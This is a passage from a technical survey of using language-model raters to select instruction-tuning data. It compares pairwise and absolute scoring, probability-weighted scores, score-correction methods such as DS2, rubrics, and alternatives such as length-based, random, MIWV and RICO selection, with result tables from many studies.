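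However, the model read each question at least 80 times when comparing and only once when rating. With five comparisons per question, which still means ten readings, Gemma 4 did better by comparing than by rating on the USMLE (0.384) but not on the PANCE (0.402). Most models got about 95% of the full benefit of comparing from 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that absolute ratings are worse because the model lacks information about how able the candidates are. That can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform error in the ratings wouldn't change the ranking. Tied or noisy ratings seem a more likely cause.

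A stronger model nearly matched the open-weight models' best results without comparing questions. Claude Opus 5 rated each question once and reached 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on the PANCE. The best combinations of signals from the open-weight models, including their comparisons, reached 0.447 and 0.494. Xiong and colleagues didn't have Claude compare questions, which might have worked better still.

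The evidence is less encouraging for quality than for difficulty. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models compare 1,271 arguments, each only with others on the same topic, much as TACOS compares samples within clusters. The best model, Llama 70B, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.48 with a ranking based on people's comparisons. Verdicts were fairly stable, with at most 7.75% changing between runs. The study didn't collect absolute scores, so it shows only that pairwise rating works moderately well on this task.

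Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, provide the most relevant test. Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful message. Twelve models compared replies to the same message and replies to different messages about the same group of people. The researchers also derived a preference for each pair from the models' absolute scores. They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for Qwen2.5 72B on the coherence of the replies:

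| Replies compared | Agreement, pairwise | Agreement, from absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| To the same message | 0.245 | 0.353 |
| To different messages | 0.059 | 0.076 |

Qwen did better with absolute scores than with comparisons, but across all models, prompts and criteria, the two formats did not differ significantly. Both did much worse when the replies answered different messages, so comparing replies side by side didn't solve that problem.

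The experts had scored each reply separately, and Alali and colleagues derived the correct verdicts from those scores. About half of these verdicts were ties, which disadvantages a format that usually produces a winner. The experts' standards may also have varied between messages, which would lower agreement for both formats.

#### From two answers to two training samples

Landesberg's finding that absolute scores are weak at distinguishing responses to the same prompt matters less for training data. Samples in a pool mostly have different instructions, so ranking them depends largely on differences between prompts, where GPT-5's absolute scores did better. The published figures imply that each prompt's average score correlated with the reference at about 0.53, compared with 0.27 for scores within a prompt.

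Comparison probably helps break ties between training samples too, because their scores also cluster around a few values. It probably also risks rewarding style, and that risk may be greater when the samples have different instructions. A recipe and a proof, for example, differ in length and tone for good reasons, and the rater has to ignore those differences. The risk should be smaller in a pool like Alpaca, where one model wrote every response, than in a pool merged from many sources.

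Comparison is therefore most likely to help when a capable rater gives the same score to samples of the same kind that differ in quality. A developer could score the whole pool once, then compare only the samples tied around the cutoff, showing the rater each pair in both orders. If nearly all the samples are equally good, or if they differ mainly in style, absolute scores are safer. If the money for extra comparisons could pay for a better rater instead, the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 suggest trying the better rater first.

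## Can absolute scores be corrected without comparing samples?

Scoring each sample alone takes far fewer model calls than comparing samples, so a developer may prefer to correct absolute scores. Depending on the fault, the developer can use the probabilities behind each score, adjust a score using the scores of similar samples, or give the rater a more detailed prompt.

| Repair | Noise between runs | Heaping | Raters using the scale differently | Harshness towards some kinds of sample |
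|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted score | Removes it | Reduces it, unless the rater is very confident | No effect | No effect |
| Correction from similar samples | Reduces it | No effect | Seems to reduce it | No effect |
| Rubric or graded examples | Little effect | Untested | Not reliable | Untested |

### Using the rater's probabilities

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the prompt asks for a single number, the developer can read the probability of every grade and average them:

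weighted score = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k), over all grades k

The division allows for the small chance that the model writes something other than a grade. Suppose a rater gives two samples a 4 out of 5, with these probabilities:

| Sample | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely grade | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 1.05 + 2.40 + 0.25 = 3.7 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.15 + 2.80 + 1.25 = 4.2 |

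The weighted scores break the tie and don't depend on which token the model samples. They still depend on the wording of the prompt, and they keep any offset, including one that rounding would hide. If a poem and a recipe both deserve a 4.1 and the rater scores the poem 0.2 too low, both round to 4, but the weighted scores put the recipe ahead.

#### A test on political texts

The most thorough test of weighted scores comes from political science. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used three datasets in which people had compared pairs of texts:

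- 334 survey answers, compared by how much fear of immigration they express
- 935 campaign advertisements, compared by how negative they are about the candidates
- 3,499 statements from hearings in the US Congress, compared by how much the speaker is grandstanding

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to people's choices gave each text a reference score. Five open-weight models then either scored texts from 1 to 9 or compared them in pairs. The raw scores clustered heavily on a few values. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

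The table shows the rank correlation with the reference scores on 100 texts from each dataset, for four of the models. The prompts included five solved examples.

| Model | Fear, pairwise | Fear, weighted | Negativity, pairwise | Negativity, weighted | Grandstanding, pairwise | Grandstanding, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
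| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Weighted scores did better in ten of the twelve cases and equally well in the other two. The fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, also did better with weighted scores on negativity (0.90 against 0.84) and grandstanding (0.65 against 0.54).

Weighted scores outperformed pairwise comparison, even though comparison used far more computation. Each text appeared in about 20 to 38 comparisons on average, and the models processed every pair in four versions to cancel position bias. Comparison therefore required processing each text roughly 80 to 150 times, while a weighted score required processing it once.

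Licht and colleagues also report that comparisons beat raw scores, but their main results table compares them only with weighted scores, so it doesn't show by how much. If both findings hold, much of the benefit of comparing may come from breaking ties, which a developer can do with less computation by using probabilities. In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, however, GPT-4o was slightly better at judging chatbots' answers with comparisons than with weighted scores.

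Comparisons did have one advantage on fear and grandstanding, where they gave more accurate distances between texts for all four models in the table. This matters to a political scientist but not to a developer who keeps the top m samples, because that requires only their order.

The reference scores may contain errors too. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of survey answers on which Qwen2.5 72B's weighted scores and the reference scores strongly disagreed. Four people, two of them co-authors, judged the pairs without knowing which method had scored which text higher. A majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the reference on only one.

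A training pool is harder to rate than these datasets because each dataset contains one kind of text and the prompt defined precisely what to measure. The study therefore doesn't test whether weighted scores work across texts as different as poems, proofs and recipes.

#### When the probabilities don't help

If a rater gives one grade a probability of 99%, the weighted score is almost the same as the raw score. This happened with Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores stayed bunched near the ends of the scale after weighting. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was less confident, so weighting smoothed its scores more. Reasoning before the score can cause the same problem, because the model may put nearly all the probability on one grade by the time it finishes reasoning, so Licht and colleagues left reasoning out of their prompts. Many current models reason by default, which may make weighting less useful.

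The scale also has to suit the model's tokenizer. Licht and colleagues stopped at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) describes a similar problem with decimals: a model writing "3.8" first writes "3", so the probability of that token alone is a poor guide to the score. The paper trains the rater to write whole grades and calculates the finer score from their probabilities. This method can be awkward with a scale of 1 to 100, which was very important to TACOS's results.

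Models also favour some numbers regardless of the text. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), most models' scores agreed best with human scores on a scale of 1 to 5, and agreement changed when the range shifted, such as to 2 to 6. The paper makes agreement more stable by adjusting one model's probabilities with those of another. Weighting scores by their probabilities doesn't remove this bias on its own, because the probabilities are biased too. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) starts from weighted scores and adds a separate correction.

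When a company provides few or no token probabilities for its model, a developer can estimate the same quantity by asking for several scores and averaging them. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested this on a range of chatbot tasks in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*. The average of five GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores, compared with 0.635 for a single score without random sampling. Using the most common of the five scores gave a lower correlation than the average did, at 0.647, probably because it discards the same information that rounding does.

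#### SelectIT

An earlier method, from 2024, used probabilities to rate instruction-tuning data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, had three LLaMA-2 models rate a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. The method combines three steps:

1. Each model rates the sample from 1 to 5, and SelectIT multiplies the most likely grade by a measure of the model's confidence.
2. Each model does this with five differently worded prompts. SelectIT averages the results and lowers the average if they vary.
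3. SelectIT averages the three models' scores, weighted by their number of parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore gets 78% of the weight.

The first step doesn't use the weighted average. With K grades, the formula is

token score = top grade × Σ |P(k) − P(top grade)| / (K − 1)

With five grades, the part after the top grade simplifies to (5 × P(top grade) − 1) / 4. It takes no account of whether the rest of the probability lies above or below the top grade, and this can produce strange rankings:

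| Rater's probabilities | Weighted score | SelectIT's token score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% for 4, 40% for 5 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 60% for 4, 40% for 3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

SelectIT ranks a sample that certainly deserves a 3 above one that deserves either a 4 or a 5. It would rank the uncertain sample equal to one that certainly deserves a 2.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 models on the top 20% of samples and averaged their results over six benchmarks and three runs:

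| Training data | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 34.1 | 44.7 |
| AlpaGasus-style selection | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| SelectIT, token probabilities only | 34.5 | 45.1 |
| SelectIT, five prompts only | 35.3 | 45.9 |
| SelectIT, three models only | 35.1 | 45.5 |
| SelectIT, all three steps | 36.2 | 47.1 |

Token probabilities helped least on both models, perhaps because of this formula. Using several prompts helped most, which makes sense given how much trivial changes to a prompt can affect scores. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled the penalty for disagreement between prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 36.2 to 34.4. The comparison also lacks a random selection of the same size.

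Averaging scores from several raters could reduce the effect of differences in their offsets, but these three raters came from one model family, and one of them had most of the weight. Averaging would not remove any offset they share.

### Correcting scores from similar samples

In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) use a method called DS2 to look for wrong scores without human ratings. They assume that a sample and its two nearest neighbours, the samples most similar to it in content, have the same true score. Therefore, if the rater gives them different scores, at least one must be wrong.

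To see how this reveals the rater's error rates, suppose the rater only calls samples "good" or "bad". Half the pool is good. The rater calls 80% of the good samples good, and wrongly calls 10% of the bad ones good. In a group of three neighbours, the chances are:

- one particular sample is called good: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%
- two particular samples are both called good: 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 32.5%
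- all three are called good: 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 25.7%

The developer doesn't know the values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, but can count how often each pattern occurs in the pool. That gives three equations with three unknowns. These have two mirror-image solutions, and the developer picks the one in which the rater is right more often than wrong.

DS2 does the same with six grades, from 0 to 5. The result is a matrix T, in which

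T(i, j) = P(rater reports j, given that the true score is i)

A perfect rater would have 1s along the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The full method works as follows:

1. A rater scores every sample from 1 to 10, and DS2 merges the lowest four grades and the highest two to leave six.
2. Another model converts each sample into a list of numbers that represents its content, and DS2 finds the two nearest neighbours.
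3. DS2 counts the patterns of agreement and estimates T, along with the share of samples that truly deserve each grade.
4. For each grade, it estimates how many of the reported scores are wrong. In the example, 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45, or 89%, of the samples called good really are good, so 11% of those scores are suspect.
5. It ranks the samples with that grade by how well they agree with their neighbours, and changes the scores of those that agree least.
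6. It sorts the pool by corrected score. Among samples with the same score, it favours those least like their neighbours, for diversity.

In step 5, Pang and colleagues change a score only when the method's confidence is high enough. Many samples score 3, so without this safeguard, neighbouring samples would pull many high scores down to 3.

#### Results with 10,000 samples

The pool contained about 300,000 samples from five datasets, including Alpaca. Pang and colleagues had three models rate all of it, selected 10,000 samples with each set of ratings, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

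| Rater | AlpaGasus-style selection | DS2 without correction | DS2 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Random selection scored 57.4 and the whole pool 57.7. Correcting the scores added 0.4 to 1.2 points. The version without correction beat AlpaGasus-style selection by 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the preference for unusual samples seems to have contributed at least as much as the correction.

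Gains this small could partly be chance, because the individual benchmarks moved a lot. With GPT-4o mini's ratings, correction raised the score on GSM, a set of school maths problems, by 5.5 points, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2-point average gain. With Llama's ratings, one benchmark rose by 6.2 points and another fell by 4.8. However, the average rose in all six cases tested with GPT-4o mini's ratings, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Pang and colleagues applied the correction to three selection methods, including AlpaGasus-style selection and DEITA, and repeated all three with Mistral 7B as the trained model.

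Correction also narrowed the gap between the best and worst raters at four of the five selection sizes, from 2,500 to 40,000 samples. This suggests that correction can compensate for some differences between raters.

#### What neighbours can't reveal

The calculation assumes that the rater makes its errors independently on the three neighbours. An offset breaks this assumption. If a rater scores every maths sample one point too low, three neighbouring maths samples that deserve a 4 all get a 3. DS2 does not correct these scores because they agree with each other.

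DS2 also uses one matrix for the whole pool, which assumes that the rater makes the same errors on code as on poems. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating errors separately for different groups of samples. That could help if the rater is noisier on some kinds of sample, but agreement between neighbours still couldn't reveal a constant offset in the rater's scores.

The more basic problem is that DS2 and TACOS make opposite assumptions about similar samples. TACOS compares similar samples side by side to find out which is better, whereas DS2 assumes they are equally good and treats any difference in their scores as an error.

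Pang and colleagues publish examples that support each view. One group includes three requests for three applications of artificial intelligence, with almost identical responses, yet GPT-4o mini scored the samples 4, 3 and 1. These differences look like noise, and averaging them out would improve the scores. Another group includes two questions about the colour of Mars. The sample answered with "Rusty Red" got a 2, and the one answered with a full sentence explaining that Mars is called the Red Planet got a 5. The second response is more informative, though a three-point gap seems too large. Comparing the two samples would preserve the difference in quality, whereas DS2 is based on the assumption that there is none.

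Correctness causes a similar problem. Right and wrong answers to the same sum may differ by one digit, so they will probably be neighbours. Pang and colleagues reply that their prompt covers rarity, complexity and informativeness as well as correctness, and that the matrix can tolerate some violations because it averages over the whole pool. However, their published prompt doesn't list correctness as a criterion, and averaging protects the matrix more than the individual scores that DS2 changes.

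They also point out that neighbours' scores agree more closely after correction. With Llama's ratings, the share of samples that scored, on average, within one grade of their neighbours rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. But the correction moves each sample's score towards its neighbours' scores, so agreement would rise even if the assumption were false.

#### Rewriting the low-scored samples

A follow-up, *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2025), rewrote low-scored samples instead of discarding them. Yang and colleagues rated a pool of the same five datasets with GPT-4o mini, corrected the scores with DS2's method, and took 123,786 samples with scores of 0 to 2. GPT-4o mini then combined related samples into 54,888 new ones, and checked and repaired them.

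| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scored samples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| High-scored samples | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Whole pool | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Rewritten samples | 52.2 | 57.4 |

Training on high-scored samples clearly beat training on low-scored ones, so the corrected scores contain useful information. But when Yang and colleagues trained Llama on the low-scored samples with the longest responses, it scored 57.0, slightly above the result for the high-scored set. The rewritten samples did best, even though only 14 of the 30 that the researchers checked by hand met all five criteria.

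### Rubrics and graded examples

A rubric is a written guide to what each grade means. Including the same rubric in every rating prompt should make the rater's standard vary less from sample to sample. However, most tests measure whether a rubric makes scores more accurate or more repeatable, which is not quite the same as whether it keeps the standard consistent across samples.

Yamauchi and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. Their main benchmark covers nine types of task, with criteria written by hand. These are the results for GPT-4o, which scored every response five times:

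| Prompt | Correlation with human scores | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.909 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.921 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 |

Adding criteria made GPT-4o's scores more accurate but hardly changed their agreement between runs. The correlation covers many different tasks, so part of the improvement may come from a score of 4 meaning more nearly the same thing on each task. This is indirect evidence that rubrics make scores more consistent across items. Describing only the lowest and highest grades worked at least as well as describing all five, and such a rubric is quicker to write.

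However, the benchmark's criteria were specific to each item. Writing a rubric by hand for each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples would be impractical, and a general rubric that suits both poems and code has to be vaguer.

In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the more detailed instructions that steadied scores barely improved the raters' ability to tell good dialogue from bad. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale helped more. For most raters and criteria, the estimated share of variation in measured quality that reflected real differences between dialogues rose from 70–87% to 90–95%. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

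The choice of rubric can greatly change the ranking. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) scored the same 199 outputs with two rubrics intended to measure the same thing, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.127. Under one rubric, outputs that a model had produced without its memory also scored higher than those produced with it, whereas human evaluators preferred the outputs produced with memory. A rater can therefore apply a rubric consistently and still select the wrong samples.

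*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reviews ways to make rubrics more specific, such as splitting a broad criterion into a checklist of simpler decisions. A checklist might make it harder for a rater to mark poems down without a specific reason, but its items would still have to suit every kind of sample.

#### Examples with known grades

A developer can also show the rater a few samples that already have grades. This is technically a form of comparison, but the graded samples are the same for the whole pool, and each new sample still needs only one call.

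Licht and colleagues found that five random examples usually helped, sometimes substantially. The examples raised the correlation for fear of immigration from 0.63 to 0.81 with Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 0.81 to 0.87 with the 72-billion-parameter version. Choosing examples to represent different points on the scale was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

*Taming Variability* (2025) includes examples with low, medium and high scores in the prompt to keep scores from clustering, but doesn't compare the results with those from a prompt without examples. Tiwari's prompt described five ranges of a 100-point scale, but both models still gave responses much higher scores than the human graders did.

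None of these studies tests whether a rubric or a set of examples makes a rater equally strict on poems and proofs. Licht and colleagues took the examples in their prompts from the same dataset as the texts being scored, and a graded poem may not help a rater much with grading a proof. A developer who suspects that a rater is stricter on one kind of sample than another could apply Sunkavalli's correction for harsh essay graders to each kind separately, using a few samples of each that people have graded on the same scale.

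## Do better ratings lead to better trained models?

The simplest way to test whether scores help select better training data is to keep the instructions fixed and use the scores only to choose the responses. In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a pool in which 19 models had answered every instruction and reward models had scored the answers. They picked 1,000 instructions and trained Llama 3.2 3B on either the highest-scored answer to each or a random one. With four ways of picking the instructions, the model trained on the highest-scored answers scored 0.05 to 0.51 points higher on MT-Bench than the one trained on random answers. With a fifth, random answers did slightly better (4.47 against 4.41).

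To be worth using on a whole pool, however, ratings have to beat two methods that don't need a rater at all.

### Picking the longest responses

Sorting a pool by response length takes almost no compute. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses beat the same model trained on LIMA's hand-picked samples, winning 46.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and losing 28.3%. Selecting by length also beat AlpaGasus-style selection in two of their four AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons and narrowly lost the other two. On DEITA's weaker pool, selecting by length came within 0.02 MT-Bench points of using the trained scorer.

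Selecting data by length can also help on benchmarks with fixed answers, where an evaluator's preference for long answers can't affect the score. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) clustered two large data pools and chose 10,000 samples by length from across the clusters. Llama 3 8B averaged 56.2 and 55.5 when trained on selections from the two pools, while the best of five random selections reached 54.0 and 54.4. But with Qwen2-7B, selecting by length did no better than an average random selection on one pool and slightly worse on the other.

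Part of the explanation may be that long responses contain more to learn from. Capping the data at 1,000 samples doesn't cap the number of tokens, so choosing the longest samples gives the model much more text to train on. But even with the number of tokens held equal, the ratio of response length to prompt length was the best predictor in the study by Necula and colleagues.

Necula and colleagues also checked whether length ratio explained the success of another measure, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. On one dataset, samples with middling similarity had worked best, but that advantage disappeared when they removed the samples with the highest length ratios. Removing the samples with the highest similarity hardly changed the results for length ratio. These findings rest on the models' loss on unseen samples. A language-model evaluator's scores for the same models overlapped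 heavily, so the benefit to the models' answers is less certain.

### Picking at random

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two pools, of about 1 million and 440,000 samples, choosing 10,000 each time. None consistently beat random selection by more than a point. SelectIT, the only method based on ratings, scored below the random average in all four combinations of model and pool. Xia and colleagues left out AlpaGasus and DEITA because of the cost and ran SelectIT with small raters, so the results are weak evidence about how well selection could work with a strong rater.

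Across their five random runs with Llama 3 8B and the larger pool, the average score ranged from 51.6 to 54.0 by chance alone. Pairwise labels added 0.7 points in Introspective Training, and correcting scores with DS2 added 0.4 to 1.2. Those studies used other models and benchmarks, but differences of this size need repeated runs before anyone can rely on them.

*RICO* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes three rating methods on Alpaca. The table combines its results with the earlier ones. All results are averages over several benchmarks, and the table gives both differences where a study tested two models.

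| Selection by ratings | Pool | Samples selected | Points above or below random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus, in the RICO paper | 52,000 | 7,800 | −0.1 |
| DEITA, in the RICO paper | 52,000 | 7,800 | +0.1 |
| SelectIT, in the RICO paper | 52,000 | 7,800 | −0.7 |
| AlpaGasus-style, in the DS2 paper | 300,000 | 10,000 | +0.7 to +1.3 |
| DS2 with corrected scores | 300,000 | 10,000 | +2.8 to +4.0 |
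| SelectIT, tested by Xia and colleagues | 440,000 | 10,000 | −2.2 and −0.4 |
| SelectIT, tested by Xia and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | −1.2 and −0.1 |

Ratings do not stop helping at any clear pool size. DS2 produces the largest gains, but it also favours unusual samples. DataMaster, from August 2026, beat random selection in all 18 of its tests, but rating is only the last of its four stages.

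Selecting varied samples can by itself provide much of the improvement over random selection. When Li and colleagues drew random samples equally from 30 clusters, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 6.72 on MT-Bench, up from 6.36 without clusters. Choosing the most difficult instructions from the same 30 clusters gave 6.74. Their full method, which combines three measures and uses 10 clusters, scored higher, at 7.10.

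#### Very large pools

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested methods for selecting 10,000 samples for each of seven tasks, from both a pool of 5.8 million samples and a 200,000-sample subset of it. Four of the seven methods they could run on both pools did worse with the larger one, even though it contained more good samples.

Ivison and colleagues didn't test a language-model rater, but there is reason to expect similar trouble with one, because a fixed bias toward one kind of example skews the selection more as the selection gets stricter. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of poems and recipes, with the same bell-shaped spread of quality, and the rater scores recipes half a standard deviation too high. If the developer keeps the top 18%, as AlpaGasus did, recipes make up about 68% of the selection. If the developer keeps the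 top 0.2%, roughly the share in Ivison and colleagues' test, recipes make up about 84%.

The best method in the study was RDS+, which starts from example questions for the tasks the developer cares about and picks the samples whose representations in the model are most similar to those of the examples. With a budget of 326,000 samples from the full pool, it averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for random selection balanced across sources and 49.5 for a human-designed mixture. Most of these runs took their example questions from the same benchmarks used for testing, which makes selection easier. When Ivison and colleagues used questions from a separate chatbot benchmark instead, the average was 50.4. On a newer pool, RDS+ with the chatbot questions scored 67.3, well below the 74.7 for random selection.

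### What the model already knows

The success of RDS+ fits a more basic objection to rating samples, which is that a sample's usefulness depends on the model that will train on it. A token that the model already predicts with 99% probability adds 0.01 to the loss, while a token predicted with 10% probability adds 2.3. A perfect answer about the capital of France therefore teaches almost nothing to a model that already knows the capital. A rater that sees only the sample gives it the same high score whichever model the developer plans to train.

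However, a model may also find a response improbable because the response is wrong. *D3* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each sample by multiplying three quantities: how hard it is for the model, how reliable a second language model judges it to be, and how far it is from the samples already selected. A model trained on 5% of Alpaca selected this way had a winning score of 1.27 against one trained on the full set, compared with 0.97 for random selection. The comparison doesn't include selection by the reliability rating alone, so it can't show how much the other two factors add.

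#### Model Instruction Weakness Value

Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, use no rater at all. Their measure, the Model Instruction Weakness Value (MIWV), tests whether a worked example helps the model:

1. Find the other sample in the pool that is most similar to the one being scored.
2. Measure the model's average loss on the sample's response, given only its instruction.
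3. Measure the loss again with the similar sample in the prompt as an example.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, and keep the samples with the highest results.

If the loss is 1.2 without the example and 1.5 with it, the MIWV is 0.3. Jiang and colleagues take a high value to mean that the model lacks the skill, since even an example didn't help. A high value can also mean that the pool contains nothing similar, which they welcome because choosing such samples makes the selection more varied.

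MIWV has no check for wrong answers, so a sample may also get a higher value because its answer is wrong. Suppose a sample wrongly gives Lyon as the capital of France, and its closest neighbour correctly gives Madrid for Spain. The Madrid example may make the model more confident in "Paris", which raises the loss on "Lyon" and therefore the MIWV.

Jiang and colleagues compared it with rating methods by training LLaMA2-7B on parts of Alpaca. GPT-4 then judged each model's responses to 218 test instructions against those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The table shows winning scores.

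| Selection | 1% of Alpaca | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| DEITA | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| SelectIT | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| MIWV | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.23 |

MIWV leads at every size, but its lead over AlpaGasus shrinks from 0.14 to 0.06, which is a net 14 verdicts out of 218. MIWV took 85 minutes to score the pool, and AlpaGasus took 120.

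The study also shows that a rater would have ranked these samples differently. GPT-4 rated 100 samples from the top 5% by MIWV and 100 from the bottom 5% on six qualities, such as depth and clarity. The two groups' averages differed by less than a point on a 10-point scale for every quality.

#### RICO

MIWV measures how little another sample helps with the sample being rated. RICO instead measures how much that sample helps with other tasks. It uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions.

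1. Collect 1,020 instructions with good responses, separate from the pool and the benchmarks.
2. Put a candidate sample in the prompt before each instruction, and measure the model's perplexity on the good response.
3. Repeat with meaningless text of the same length in place of the sample. This step is needed because a longer prompt tends to lower perplexity whatever it contains.
4. Calculate the score for each instruction, then average over all of them:

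score = (perplexity with meaningless text − perplexity with the sample) / perplexity with neither

5. Train a classifier to recognise high-scoring samples, and use it to select from the whole pool.

If the perplexity on a response is 10 with nothing added, 9 with meaningless text and 7 with the sample, the score is 0.2, which is the difference between 9 and 7 divided by 10. Scoring all of Alpaca this way would take 53 million measurements. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,500 samples to avoid most of those measurements.

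They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15% of Alpaca, chosen in different ways. The last column gives the RICO model's winning score in GPT-4's head-to-head comparisons.

| Selection | Instruction following | Knowledge | Reasoning | All 12 benchmarks | RICO's winning score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.13 | 45.18 | 46.89 | 40.52 | 1.39 |
| AlpaGasus | 16.39 | 45.14 | 45.29 | 40.42 | 1.23 |
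| DEITA | 15.20 | 45.46 | 45.92 | 40.65 | 1.32 |
| SelectIT | 13.42 | 44.25 | 45.74 | 39.86 | 1.34 |
| RICO | 25.52 | 46.71 | 47.09 | 43.37 | – |

RICO beats all three rating methods by at least 2.7 points on average. Nearly four-fifths of its lead over random selection comes from the two instruction-following benchmarks. The 15% budget also favors RICO, because Yang and colleagues chose it after seeing that RICO's benchmark average peaked there.

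The paper's headline gain of 5.42 points over the full dataset probably shouldn't all be credited to the ratings either. The full dataset scored 37.95, and random selection beat it by 2.57 points. Training on fewer Alpaca samples seems to have helped this model, whichever samples it used.

### When the rater and the evaluator share a taste

In the RICO results, AlpaGasus and random selection score about the same on the benchmarks, but in GPT-4's judgments AlpaGasus comes clearly closer to RICO than random selection does. Ratings may improve conversational answers in ways that the benchmarks don't measure. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rater in AlpaGasus, chose samples in a style that GPT-4 also rates highly.

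If the model that rates the training data and the model that evaluates the results share a bias, measured performance can rise without any gain in quality. Suppose the evaluator adds a point for every 100 words. One model deserves a 6 and writes 100 words, and another deserves a 5.5 and writes 200. The evaluator gives them 7 and 7.5, so the worse model wins. A rater with the same bias will tend to choose long samples, and models trained on those tend to write long answers. The developer then sees a higher win rate and concludes that the ratings worked. The risk is greatest when the same model is both rater and evaluator, as GPT-4 was for TACOS.

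Several studies show evaluators and other tests disagreeing in this way:

- In Ivison and colleagues' test with 326,000 samples, one method scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, against 43.2 for balanced random selection. Its average over all seven tests was 35.7, the lowest of any method. They link its AlpacaEval result to a preference for text written by GPT models.
- LLaMA2-7B trained on RICO's top 1% of Alpaca scored 30.4 on AlpacaEval, up from 21.8 with the full set. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey their instructions, it fell from 15.5 to 5.3.
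- With MIWV's top 1%, the same base model gained nearly 12 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.9 on the average of four fixed-answer benchmarks.

#### Controlling for length

A shared taste for length is the easiest to test for, and Zhao and colleagues did so in two ways. First, they stopped the models trained on all of Alpaca and on the AlpaGasus selection from ending an answer before the 150th token. This made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on the longest responses. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 both still preferred that model's answers. But forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped probably makes its answers worse, so this test is a little unfair to the other two models.

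In the second, more natural test, they asked Mistral-7B models for a certain number of paragraphs, or for as few words as possible, until the answers were close in length. The model trained on the longest responses then averaged 184 tokens against 197 for the model trained on full Alpaca, and 158 against 143 for the one trained on AlpaGasus. Both evaluators still preferred it. Letting their best LLaMA2-7B model write more didn't raise its win rate, which went from 7.88% to 7.83% as its answers grew from 1,801 to 2,478 on AlpacaEval's measure of length.

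So the success of long training samples doesn't come only from long answers. These tests don't rule out the same explanation for the rating methods, though, and they don't test other shared preferences, such as tone and formatting.

### Training settings can reverse the result

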